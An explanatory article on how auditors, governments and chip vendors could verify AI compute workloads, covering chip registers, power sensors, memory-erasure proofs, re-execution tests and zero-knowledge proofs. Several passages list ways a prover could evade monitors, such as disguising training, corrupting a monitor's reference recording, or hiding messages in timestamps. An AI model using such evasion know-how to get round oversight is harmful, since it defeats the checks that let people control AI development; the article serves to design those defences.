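# How auditors, governments and vendors could jointly verify what AI chips are used for

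## What is workload verification, and why does it need several parties?

Companies train and run large AI systems on specialised processors called AI chips, installed by the thousand in data centres. A workload is a computing job on those chips, such as training a model or using one to answer users' requests. Workload verification means checking from outside whether somebody's account of their workloads is true. Interest in it has grown because laws and proposed agreements now attach conditions to large amounts of AI computing, and these conditions do little unless outsiders can check whether the chips' owner meets them.

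Suppose a company may run an AI model only after the model has passed a safety test, and a company declares that one of its clusters, a group of 10,000 chips wired together, served only an approved model last month. The company, which runs the chips and makes the claim, is the prover, and whoever checks the claim is the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research institute RAND, borrows both terms from computer security. In that paper, the prover may be a private firm or a government, and the verifier may be a government body or a third party.

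An outsider cannot verify what a company's AI chips are used for by trying its product, because the public service reveals nothing about non-public work on the same chips. A dishonest company might also recognise a tester from their questions or internet address and give them a better-behaved model than other users get. The outsider needs internal records: a list of jobs, the model and code behind each one, the requests received and answers sent, and some measure of how hard the chips worked. But the company could fabricate such records afterwards, and it has good reason to withhold genuine ones because they contain trade secrets and customers' data.

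A commitment stops the prover from rewriting records later. The prover (or a device on its network) runs each record through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, and sends the verifier only the string. The string does not reveal the record, and nobody can in practice construct a different record that yields the same string. If the verifier asks months later to check a particular hour, the prover has to produce the original data or the strings will not match. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) bases both of its main designs on commitments. In each design, the original records go to a neutral data centre, where code that both sides have reviewed examines them and releases only a result.

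A company could commit to an invented log, because a commitment fixes a record but doesn't show that it is true. To test for this, the verifier picks some of the committed records at random. Those jobs are then re-executed with the same models and inputs to check whether they produce the recorded results. Attestation relies on the chip itself. A chip can hold a secret signing key that its owner cannot read, and use it to sign a statement about its identity or the software it has loaded. Trust in the signature depends on the secrecy of the key and the honesty of whoever approved the software.

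### Four ways for the claim to fail

Baker and colleagues split the verifier's task into four sub-goals. They limit it to large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips at work for several months, and they designed the split so that if all four sub-goals hold, no workload of that size can have broken the rule. For the company with the 10,000 chips they look like this:

- 1.A, declared workloads ran as claimed. The company may have served an untested model and logged the answers under the approved model's name.
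- 1.B, declared workloads obey the rule. The log may be accurate and the model still unfit, for instance because the company never obtained the approval and hoped that nobody would look.
- 2.A, known data centres hide no other large workloads. Every logged job may be genuine while the same chips spent their nights training a new model that appears in no log.
- 2.B, no hidden data centres exist. The cluster may be spotless because the forbidden work happened on other chips, at a site the company never declared.

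Taken literally, the company's claim covers only one cluster, so it could be true even if the company were breaking the rule at a hidden second site. This is why verification includes searching for undeclared sites.

A cheat needs only one opening. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the chance of catching a violation as roughly the chance at the weakest sub-goal:

P(detection) ≈ min(P₁.A, P₁.B, P₂.A, P₂.B)

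Suppose, with invented numbers, that the checks would expose a false log, a breach of the rule or a secret job in a known cluster 95 times in 100, but a hidden data centre only 20 times in 100. A prover who knows this will build the hidden data centre, so the whole system will catch about 20 violations in 100, however good the log-checking becomes. The formula is a rule of thumb, and it leaves out cost. A secret data centre is far more expensive than a mislabelled log, so a prover may prefer to mislabel the log despite the higher risk of being caught. The formula also ignores the option of splitting a forbidden workload, with half in a declared cluster and half in an undeclared one. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest a margin, such as setting the threshold for each sub-goal at half the size that the rule forbids.

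The checks also depend on each other. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers a verifier who uses a trustworthy power meter to check whether the declared work accounts for the electricity used. Its analysis has to assume that the declared computation really ran, because meter readings don't show what the power was used for. Re-execution or a cryptographic proof must separately establish that it ran. A search for secret jobs in a known cluster therefore starts from a log that somebody else has already shown to be accurate.

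An end-to-end verifier would detect a serious breach at any link in the verification chain, from the existence of the chips to the verdict on compliance. None exists, and many of the technologies in Baker and colleagues' survey have yet to be built or stress-tested. Partial verification covers only some claims, sites or links. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed proposal for partial verification, in which a device on the data centre's connections to the outside world hashes everything that passes in or out. The hashes are raw evidence that the data centre's log is accurate and that no undeclared results left through those connections. Other people must re-run the workloads and judge whether they were lawful, and the design does not cover hidden sites.

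Some claims require only partial coverage of a developer's computing. A developer who wants to show that it ran a particular test on a particular model doesn't need to prove anything about hidden data centres. Claims containing "only" or "never" are harder to prove, because the developer has to account for all the computing it could have done.

### What each party can show

The chip maker comes first in the chain. Many AI chips have a feature called secure boot, which lets them start only with approved firmware and operating software, and Baker and colleagues point out that the hardware vendor typically grants this approval. The maker is also well placed to vouch for the signing keys that attestation relies on. An investigator could learn from its sales records how many chips it shipped and to whom. Production is concentrated enough for this to be useful. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a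 June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, attributes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips to one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. The maker knows less about its chips after the sale, because buyers resell them and smugglers move them, and its sales records don't show what the chips are used to compute.

The data-centre operator knows much more about use. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), cloud companies already record the type and number of chips a customer rents, the hours of use, how the chips connect to each other, the power they draw and the network traffic, all for billing and fraud detection. The operator also controls physical access, so inspectors and monitoring equipment get in only with its help or under legal compulsion. But these records cover only one company's business. A customer can spread a large job over several clouds so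 that no single operator sees its size, and a developer with its own data centre has no outside operator to keep independent records. Billing data also don't show what a workload computes, so an operator can tell that 10,000 chips were heavily used for a month without knowing which model ran on them.

The developer has that knowledge because it holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the code, the training data and the logs of requests and answers. Without this material, nobody can re-run a job or test a model against the rule. It is also the most valuable property in the chain. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) observes that companies fear losing the insights that give them a competitive advantage and states fear exposing weaknesses in their industrial and military systems, so both restrict what outsiders can learn. Verification therefore depends on evidence from the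 developer, which is usually also the party being checked.

An auditor contributes independence and method but owns none of this evidence, so its conclusions depend on what the other parties let it see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits of AI companies on four levels. At the lowest, which auditors can reach today, a small team spends a few weeks with a system and takes the company's statements largely at face value. The next level takes months and includes samples of training logs and records of how the company allocated its computing, but can still miss undisclosed training runs and "shadow" systems. At the third level, auditors could expect to find large undisclosed runs, but only "given adequate compute accounting", which means trustworthy figures from chips and data centres. They still could not rule out tampered monitoring equipment, a compromised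 hardware supply or several parties lying together. To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay third-level auditors.

Governments can compel cooperation and can investigate without a company's invitation, which matters most for hidden data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five sources of evidence and ways to evade each: customs data on chip shipments (use older or locally made chips), bank reports on large purchases (buy through shell companies), electricity use (put the data centre inside a power plant), satellite and infrared images (release the heat into a large body of water), and whistleblowers (keep the staff very small). These sources are good at revealing that a large facility exists, but they reveal much less about what happens on the chips inside.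 Harack and colleagues conclude that a state cannot reliably learn the details of a rival's computing without that rival's cooperation.

The government and the chip maker can help show that the company has no second site, but they cannot tell which model ran at the first. The developer can document the model, but its account of its own conduct is weak evidence. The operator's meters and the auditor's tests connect the evidence about sites to the developer's account of the model, and no party can supply all the evidence alone. Some proposals therefore check one party's records against another's. In a reporting scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer notifies its government before training a highly capable model, and the computing provider confirms the notification before releasing the chips.

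### Regulators at home, rivals abroad

How far such cross-checks can be trusted depends on who is checking whom. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) distinguishes domestic verification from remote verification. In domestic verification, computing providers can act as intermediaries for the regulator, much as banks do in finance. Agreements between states would need remote verification.

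A regulator that checks firms under its own law can demand records and punish lies. It can also compare records from different firms, because chip makers, cloud companies and developers are often separate businesses. If a developer falsifies a log, the cloud company's bill may contradict it, and the cloud company has little reason to risk its licence for a customer. The regulator has fewer independent records to compare when one firm fills several of these roles, as Google does by designing AI chips, operating data centres and training models.

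Regulators have hardly begun to verify workloads. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, US and UK arrangements all relied on self-reported computing figures, with no independent technical way to confirm them. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), but the developer supplies the number. Better tools for regulators are available. Harack describes a demonstration in which the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. He thinks the underlying chip features are probably good enough for commercial models, but doubts they would hold up against a determined great power.

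Rival states are the harder case, and a current one. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Under a mutual agreement, each state would be the prover for its own chip use and the verifier for the other's. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies, and the verifier is a similar alliance that wants to use the inspection to steal weights and code.

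On that assumption, the cross-checks that serve a domestic regulator become much less useful. The operator's logs, the local auditor's report and the domestic chip maker's signatures may all come from one coordinated source, so their agreement proves very little. Foreign chips do not solve the problem, because the prover will suspect them of hidden functions. Cankaya treats every information-processing chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it made and assembled it at home. He thinks rivals are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments".

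The guarantees have to be correspondingly stronger. Brundage and colleagues reserve their top level, which they call "treaty-grade", for this kind of use. It would involve several audit teams with no shared dependencies, unannounced inspections, and the destruction of sample chips to look for tampering. They do not consider it feasible yet, but guess that it could be in late 2027 if large investments begin soon. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. The experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board cites on hardware-based checks between states disagree more sharply, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". These are all judgements about designs, because nobody has yet tried a complete system against an opponent with a state's resources.

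## Which parts of a workload's history can be checked today?

Suppose the company with 10,000 chips spends 90 days training a new model. A rule caps any training run at 5 × 10²⁵ operations and requires a safety test before release, and the company declares a run of 3 × 10²⁵. To check this, a verifier has to count and locate the chips, record what they did, confirm that the record is true and judge the run against the rule. Tools exist for each step, but researchers have measured only a few of them, usually on a single machine or a fairly small model. The best results are for inference (using a finished model to answer requests), so they help less with checking a training run.

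Baker and colleagues group the tools into six layers:

1. Security features inside the AI chips, which restrict or log what the chips run.
2. Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips so that somebody can compare it with the declared work.
3. Analog sensors such as power meters, combined with re-execution of declared work on chips that both sides have secured.
4. Whistleblower programmes.
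5. Interviews with staff.
6. National intelligence activities.

Once finished, each layer could check compliance without the other five, so the system would still work if one failed. None of the three technical layers is finished, and Baker and colleagues think a prover could probably get around them until research makes substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people need little new technology and could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. The success of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and the success of interviews depends on how well the interviewees can lie. Intelligence agencies' claims are hard for third parties to check.

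### Counting and locating the chips

A chip register lists the serial number, owner and site of every chip, and owners update it when they sell or move one. Inspectors then visit a site and compare the chips in the racks with the list. The count matters because it limits how much computing the company can have done:

C_max = N × r × t

Here N is the number of chips, r is the most operations one chip can perform per second and t is the time in seconds. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, then 10,000 chips can perform at most about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The register therefore rules out a run of 10²⁶ operations at this site. But the company could still have exceeded the cap, because 7.8 × 10²⁵ is above it and the declared run accounts for less than 40% of that maximum. Real training never reaches the peak rate, so much of the remainder may be unused capacity, but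 a count of chips can't show how much.

A verifier can check a chip's location remotely by timing a message. The verifier's server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the reply came from at most 1,500 kilometres away. Network equipment adds delay, so this limit is much larger than the true distance. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area, perhaps enough to show that a chip is still on the right continent, but not enough to identify the building. The test locates the key rather than the chip, so it works only if nobody can extract the key. It also requires the chip to have a network connection.

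These tools are simple, but governments haven't yet combined them into a system. Ansari found in April 2026 that international proposals involving chip registers were still concepts or in early negotiation. US export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips, but Ansari points out that they provide no way to check who uses a chip after the sale, or whether it reached its user through a third country.

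Inspectors can check compliance more reliably when the rule is that a data centre must be switched off. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better technical tools would let the data centres turn back on, but the verifier would then need to know what the chips are doing.

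### Recording activity on the chip

Cloud operators' billing data are the cheapest records to check. Ansari reports that software trained on this kind of data and on measurements of processor utilization has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to disguise training. The software also becomes less accurate when a customer splits training across several providers.

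A meter on the chip could count operations directly. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. Ansari considers these the weakest form of metering against a dishonest owner, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. More secure designs add new circuits. One would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each permitting only a licensed amount of computing. The blocks would have under 40,000 transistors each and take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design would put a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, to monitor all instructions and data going in and out. Nobody has yet measured how much this second design would slow the chip.

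These designs have not yet been built. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to carry them. Even a perfect meter would count operations without showing which model they trained.

Trusted execution environments are more developed. Nvidia sells them under the name confidential computing on its Hopper and Blackwell generations of graphics processors (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip. In this mode, the software that manages the machine can't read the GPU's memory, so a cloud customer can keep its data private from the cloud company. The chip can also attest that it started with approved software.

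But approved system software will run almost any program, so the attestation doesn't show which computation took place. Even when the system software is trustworthy, Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to establish which code ran and where the model and data were if the owner has tried to obscure them. For a training run on 10,000 chips, a verifier also has to check the cluster as a whole, including the connections between chips, and separate attestations aren't enough for that. The verifier also has to trust that the manufacturer built the chip to its published design. Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop a way to scan a finished chip and compare it with the design files.

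Confidential computing on the H100 turns off all the performance counters, because they could leak information about the protected data. A verifier who wants to both protect the data and count operations will need a chip with a separate meter.

### Measuring power from outside

Sensors outside the chip avoid some of this trouble, because the verifier can supply them and fit them to existing hardware. Data centres already meter their electricity, and a large training run draws a high and steady load. Training BLOOM, an open language model, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts. But a climate simulation can produce a similar load, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection mistakes other workloads for training.

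Kimpson (2026) later measured this on a small scale in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recording 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU while it was idle, training or doing inference. The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and measures the current without touching the circuit. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to only the idle and inference recordings, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar without needing examples of forbidden work.

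The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test that alternated hidden training with declared inference, it caught all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of work without hidden training.

One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. But if the observed rate held, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would together raise about 1,100 false alarms an hour, far more than inspectors could investigate. A working system would have to combine signals from many chips before alerting anyone.

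The monitor also depends on a complete and uncorrupted reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time, which made the fault obvious. It is more dangerous if the chip runs training while the verifier is recording supposedly permitted work, because the monitor can learn to accept training and raise no alarm when it happens later. Somebody therefore has to supervise the recording or check in some other way what the chip was doing.

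Kimpson's method suits a cluster that isn't supposed to train anything. But our company has declared a training run, and the experiment doesn't show whether a sensor could tell that run from a different one. To tell them apart, the verifier would have to predict how much power the declared run should use. Baker and colleagues count this prediction among the open problems, because it requires knowing how efficiently a given job could run on a given cluster. Without the prediction, the verifier can't tell whether the unexplained 60% of the chips' capacity was idle or busy with something else. Network taps could supply more detail about the work, but they expose more of the company's secrets.

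### Proving that memory was erased

Sensors and logs cover the period when the verifier is watching. A machine may hold data from before that period, such as a partly trained model that appears in no log. Erasing all memory at agreed times would destroy such data, but the verifier would need to confirm that the erasure happened.

*Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's tests of a method called proof of secure erasure. The machine fills its whole memory with values that look random, and the verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. If the machine returns them all correctly and quickly, it must have stored the values, which leaves no room for anything else.

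Sending all these values over a network would be slow. Amodo estimates two to three hours for a full rack, which holds about 500 terabytes. In its method the machine instead generates them from a short starting number. Each value is a hash of earlier ones, so a machine that threw one away would have to repeat a long series of hashes to get it back. The verifier sets a time limit that makes this impossible:

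q < γ

Here q is the number of hashes the machine can compute within the time limit, and γ is the smallest number it would need to recover a missing value. Amodo set the limit at one millisecond and γ at 65,536. Its test processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second, so q was about 40,900.

This security requires a lot of extra computing, because most of the values the machine calculates are only steps towards the ones it keeps. Filling 130 gibibytes of memory as a single block would take about 61 hours, but filling many small blocks in parallel is much faster.

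Amodo first erased a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobby computer, and filled more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory, as well as an attached drive. It then measured speeds on a server with H200 GPUs and extrapolated the results to a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system. It estimated that the process would take 43 minutes without the disks and more than 24 hours with them. Disks are slow because they can't sustain their advertised speed. A one-terabyte test drive averaged 160 mebibytes a second and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. Amodo has already corrected its first set of results, which had left out part of the security requirement.

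Some memory is always left unerased, because the machine needs a little working software during the erasure. Amodo expects to get the unerased portion below one gibibyte. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes even when heavily compressed, so it couldn't fit there. A bigger difficulty is erasing the whole cluster at once, which is necessary because data could otherwise move between machines. Network switches also have their own memory, which Amodo hasn't yet worked out how to erase.

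*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes erasing memory every few minutes as one way to hold back secret training, but this is impossible if a single erasure takes 43 minutes. An occasional erasure before an inspection period may still be practical. It would show that the machines started with empty memory, but the verifier would need another tool to find out what they did next.

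### Re-running samples of the work

A verifier can check whether a company's training log is true by repeating parts of the run. During training, the company regularly saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model's weights, and commits to each one along with the code and data. The verifier picks a stretch between two checkpoints at random, repeats the training steps from the earlier one, and compares the result with the later one.

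An honest repeat of a computation may not match the original exactly, because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. A GPU performs huge numbers of additions in parallel, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the GPU is handling.

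*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a language model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it was set to always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). Special software can remove much of this variation if the prover and verifier use identical chips and programs. They often won't, so *DiFR* presents a test that tolerates ordinary rounding differences but still detects the use of a different model.

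DiFR applies to inference. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores before picking the highest. The noise comes from a starting number called the seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce it. The verifier feeds the logged prompt and answer into a trusted copy of the model, adds the same noise and works out which token it would have picked at each position. It then measures how far the provider's token falls short:

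δ = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[p] + T·g[p])

In this formula, v is the verifier's token, p is the provider's, ℓ is the model's score, g is the noise and T is the temperature, which sets how random the answers are. If both sides pick the same token, δ is zero. If they pick different tokens and the verifier's final scores for the two are 6.02 and 6.01, rounding could easily have caused the mismatch. If the provider's token had scored only 4.5, rounding would be an unlikely cause. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the range it has seen in honest runs.

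Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, collecting about a million tokens from each model in each of nine set-ups. Five set-ups were honest and differed only in chips, software or how they split the work between GPUs. The other four contained a deliberate fault, such as a compressed model, a wrong seed or a wrong temperature. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The test detected a model compressed to 4 bits per weight almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the model's working memory at lower precision. The test also detected a compressed model after a simple attempt to disguise it, while a cruder test did little better than guessing.

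Mixed hardware made small faults harder to find. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the basic version of the test couldn't reliably distinguish a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 from honest variation between chip types. Using the same equipment on both sides solved this, and a different way of averaging the scores also helped. One software package, even when run honestly, gave results so different from the others that Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main baseline, because including it would have meant accepting some real faults too. How much variation to tolerate is therefore partly a choice, and a prover and verifier would have to agree on it beforehand.

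A related method compares compressed copies of the model's internal calculations instead of its tokens. It can recognise 4-bit compression from only two tokens, but the provider has to save extra data while the model runs. It also can't show that the model generated the text in the log, only that the model could have processed it.

Both methods check only the requests in the log, so neither can find work that the company left out. DiFR is practical to use widely because it adds almost no work for the provider, and the verifier can process a finished answer several times faster than the provider generated it.

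Two projects are now trying such tools on larger equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's own pilot, which combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200 GPUs. It also describes a testbed where the startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. There, a government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The post gives no detection rates for either project. Lucid's testbed could provide the more useful evidence, since most published tests have used attacks that the researchers chose themselves.

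Checking a training run is harder. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes growing interest in checks that would restrict a data centre to running approved models. She writes that checks on training are arguably more demanding technically, but would let some training continue. Each training step builds on the last, so small rounding differences between chips can grow during the run. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* proposed in 2024 that a third-party auditor repeat the training while controlling for these differences. The auditor would need a lot of computing power, which is one reason to repeat only samples of the run.

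A sampled stretch of training may repeat perfectly even though the company wrote the code or chose the data to mislead the verifier about the run as a whole. Baker and colleagues list tests for such code and data among the most important unsolved problems. A successful repeat shows that the logged steps lead from one checkpoint to the next, but the verifier still has to decide whether those steps fit the run the company described.

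### Zero-knowledge proofs

Re-execution requires the verifier, or a machine that both sides trust, to handle the model's weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. The company commits to its model and produces a proof that this model gave a particular answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Until recently, proving a model's computation took too long to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that it tested on a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with about 400 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 can generate proofs for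 about 110 tokens a second. Proofs have clearly become much faster to generate, though the systems differ too much for an exact comparison.

The company first takes about 39 minutes to commit to the model's weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in around 17 seconds. Producing the proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

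That is too much overhead for every request but may be acceptable for a sample. If the company had to prove one request in a thousand, chosen after it had committed to its log, the overhead would be about 7 to 9%. Cankaya's design similarly ranks such proofs second to re-execution in isolated rooms, and would use them if they mature.

Rounding is a problem here too. FlashProve works on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, while AI companies normally run models with rounded decimals. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of the 192 ordinary replies the researchers checked matched the whole-number version's top choice at every token. A company that wanted exact proofs would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its users. A looser rule that accepts some differences proves less.

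The software also needs more checking. The team used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to prove that the method and a slow reference verifier are secure. It has only tested the fast verifier, which agreed with the reference on the test cases, and it doesn't promise that the paper, the formal proofs and the working code all match. The published code is an unmaintained research prototype. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless thinks such proofs could help to check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

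FlashProve proves inference, so it can't yet help verify our training run. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* noted in 2024 that practical proofs of training existed only for simple statistical models such as linear regression. A 2026 blueprint aims to prove frontier training runs with less than 10% overhead and projects deployment in about 36 months. Those figures are targets for a design on paper, so they aren't comparable to FlashProve's measurements. Even a working proof of training would cover only the run that the company chose to prove.

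### Judging the run against the rule

If the verifier has confirmed the log, checking the cap on operations should only require adding them up, but the parties have to agree on what to count. For example, training software sometimes performs the same calculation twice to save memory, and counting the repeats raises the total. If part of the run took place at another site, the total should include those operations too, whether or not the company declared the site.

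The safety test is informative only if the model that the testers examined can be linked both to the model at the end of training and to the model that the company later released. Commitments can provide the first link, because the testers can check that the weights they receive match the final checkpoint. DiFR or a zero-knowledge proof can provide the second by connecting the tested model to the answers that users get. This is one of the more complete parts of the chain, at least for a company that logs its requests honestly.

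No tool can show that the rule itself is a good one. Baker and colleagues stress that a model may stay below a limit on operations, or below a certain score on a test of dangerous abilities, without being safe. A verifier could therefore confirm every figure in the company's declaration without learning whether the new model is dangerous. Limits on operations also become outdated quickly. Ansari notes that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, while more efficient methods let developers achieve the same abilities with less computing.

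| Link | Tool | Maturity in 2026 | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | Register and inspections | Simple methods, but international registers are still proposals | Chips that never entered the register, or what the listed chips computed |
| Locate the chips | Signal delay | Simple physics, but needs a secure key in each chip | The exact building, or the location of chips that don't answer |
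| Find undeclared sites | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Usable now, with unknown effectiveness | That no site has been missed |
| Record activity | Operators' records and classifiers | Usable where the operator cooperates | Disguised work, or work spread over several operators |
| Record activity | On-chip metering | Debugging counters exist, but tamper-resistant meters are still designs | Which model the operations trained |
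| Record activity | Trusted execution environments | Commercial products | Which computation ran, or whether the chip matches its published design |
| Record activity | Power and current sensors | Site meters in use, and a laboratory test of GPU current | Which model ran, or hidden training if the reference recording is corrupt |
| Clear old data | Proof of secure erasure | Small tests, with times for large systems extrapolated | What ran before or after the erasure |
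| Confirm inference | Re-execution with DiFR | Tests on models of up to 30 billion parameters, and a pilot under way | Requests missing from the log, or some small changes on mixed hardware |
| Confirm inference | Zero-knowledge proofs | Prototype at 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time | Any work outside the proof |
| Confirm training | Sampled re-execution | Research, with important problems unsolved | That code and data weren't designed to mislead the verifier |
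| Confirm training | Zero-knowledge proofs | Design on paper for frontier models | Any training outside the proof |
| Judge the run | Operation totals and safety tests | Tests in use, but totals depend on the earlier links | That obeying the rule makes the model safe |

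## How could two rivals audit each other's data centres without sharing secrets?

Most tools that check a workload in detail need a machine that handles the prover's secrets. Re-execution uses the model's weights, and a network tap copies customers' requests. A domestic regulator can appoint a contractor to run this machine and can prosecute anyone who misuses it. Suppose instead that a rival country's government is checking the company with 10,000 chips. If the company supplies the machine, the government can't rely on the results, because the company could have programmed it to approve everything. If the government supplies it, the machine will process the company's most valuable data and may secretly send some of it back to that government.

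Under a mutual agreement, the two governments need mutual auditability, meaning that each can check the other's workloads and also what the other's monitoring equipment does and reports. A government that can't check the equipment has little reason to let it into its data centres.

### Why a jointly trusted chip is hard to make

The simplest solution would be a checking computer that both sides trust. They could agree on a design, watch the factory make the chips and inspect the result. But Cankaya advises researchers to give this approach very low priority for general-purpose processors and AI chips, because inspection can miss sabotage. He cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by altering only its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. The change added no components and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope could hardly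 detect it. A commenter on Cankaya's draft said that tests of the chip's random-number output would expose this particular attack, but accepted the wider point that attackers are inventive.

Harack and colleagues add that any technique for checking the whole structure of a finished advanced chip would destroy it. Inspectors could take apart a sample but would have to assume the surviving chips were the same. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify chip design and manufacture, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. The owner also can't repair this kind of sabotage with a software update.

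The checking computer also depends on other chips. If its data arrive by optical fibre, for example, a signal processor has to turn the light into bits, and that processor could be sabotaged too. Cankaya notes that securing the supply chain for such parts takes years even when only one country's security agencies need to trust them. Nuclear arms control researchers have worked for three decades on electronics that both sides can trust and, by his account, have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

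Harack and colleagues see some hope in simple monitoring devices, which two states might be able to produce together in an older factory because they don't need the most advanced manufacturing. Cankaya's design avoids jointly trusted processors. Each side trusts only a computer it made itself, the computers all receive the same data, and no verdict leaves until their results agree. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple physical ones without computing logic, such as optical components and enclosures.

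### One request, from the server to the verdict

The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published Cankaya's working paper on 23 June 2026. He released this draft partly so that specialists could correct it. Nobody has built the complete system, which he wants to fit to existing data centres within weeks or months, using mostly parts already on sale. He expects governments and companies to accept it only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

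Suppose an agreement allows only approved models and bans certain uses, such as fraud. A customer asks a company's approved model to translate a letter.

The request travels over an optical fibre to a pod, a group of a few hundred chips that work together. A network tap on the fibre copies everything that enters or leaves the pod, including the letter, the translation, file transfers and other customers' traffic. The tap divides this stream into groups of packets (the small units in which networks carry data) and hashes each group. It has fixed circuits and no software, so it can't detect where one request ends and another begins. Cankaya chose this limitation because such a simple device gives an attacker few ways to break into it.

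Only the hashes leave the site. The company receives a copy and recomputes them from its own record of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. Each side notes when the hashes arrive, so the tap doesn't have to send timestamps, which could hide a message in their last digits.

The company keeps the traffic, or enough information to reproduce it exactly. It also writes a manifest, an index that matches ranges of hashes to particular files and requests. The verifier may receive a version with only general labels, such as "prompt completion" or "file download", to help it choose what to check. The manifest is only the company's claim, but examining the underlying data would expose a false label.

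Some weeks later, the verifier picks a set of hashes at random, which happens to include those for the letter. It sends its selection to a sealed room inside the company's data centre. The room contains at least three small computer clusters, supplied by the company, the verifier and a third party. The clusters use different hardware and software, so that one flaw is unlikely to affect them all. The installation might fit into three server racks.

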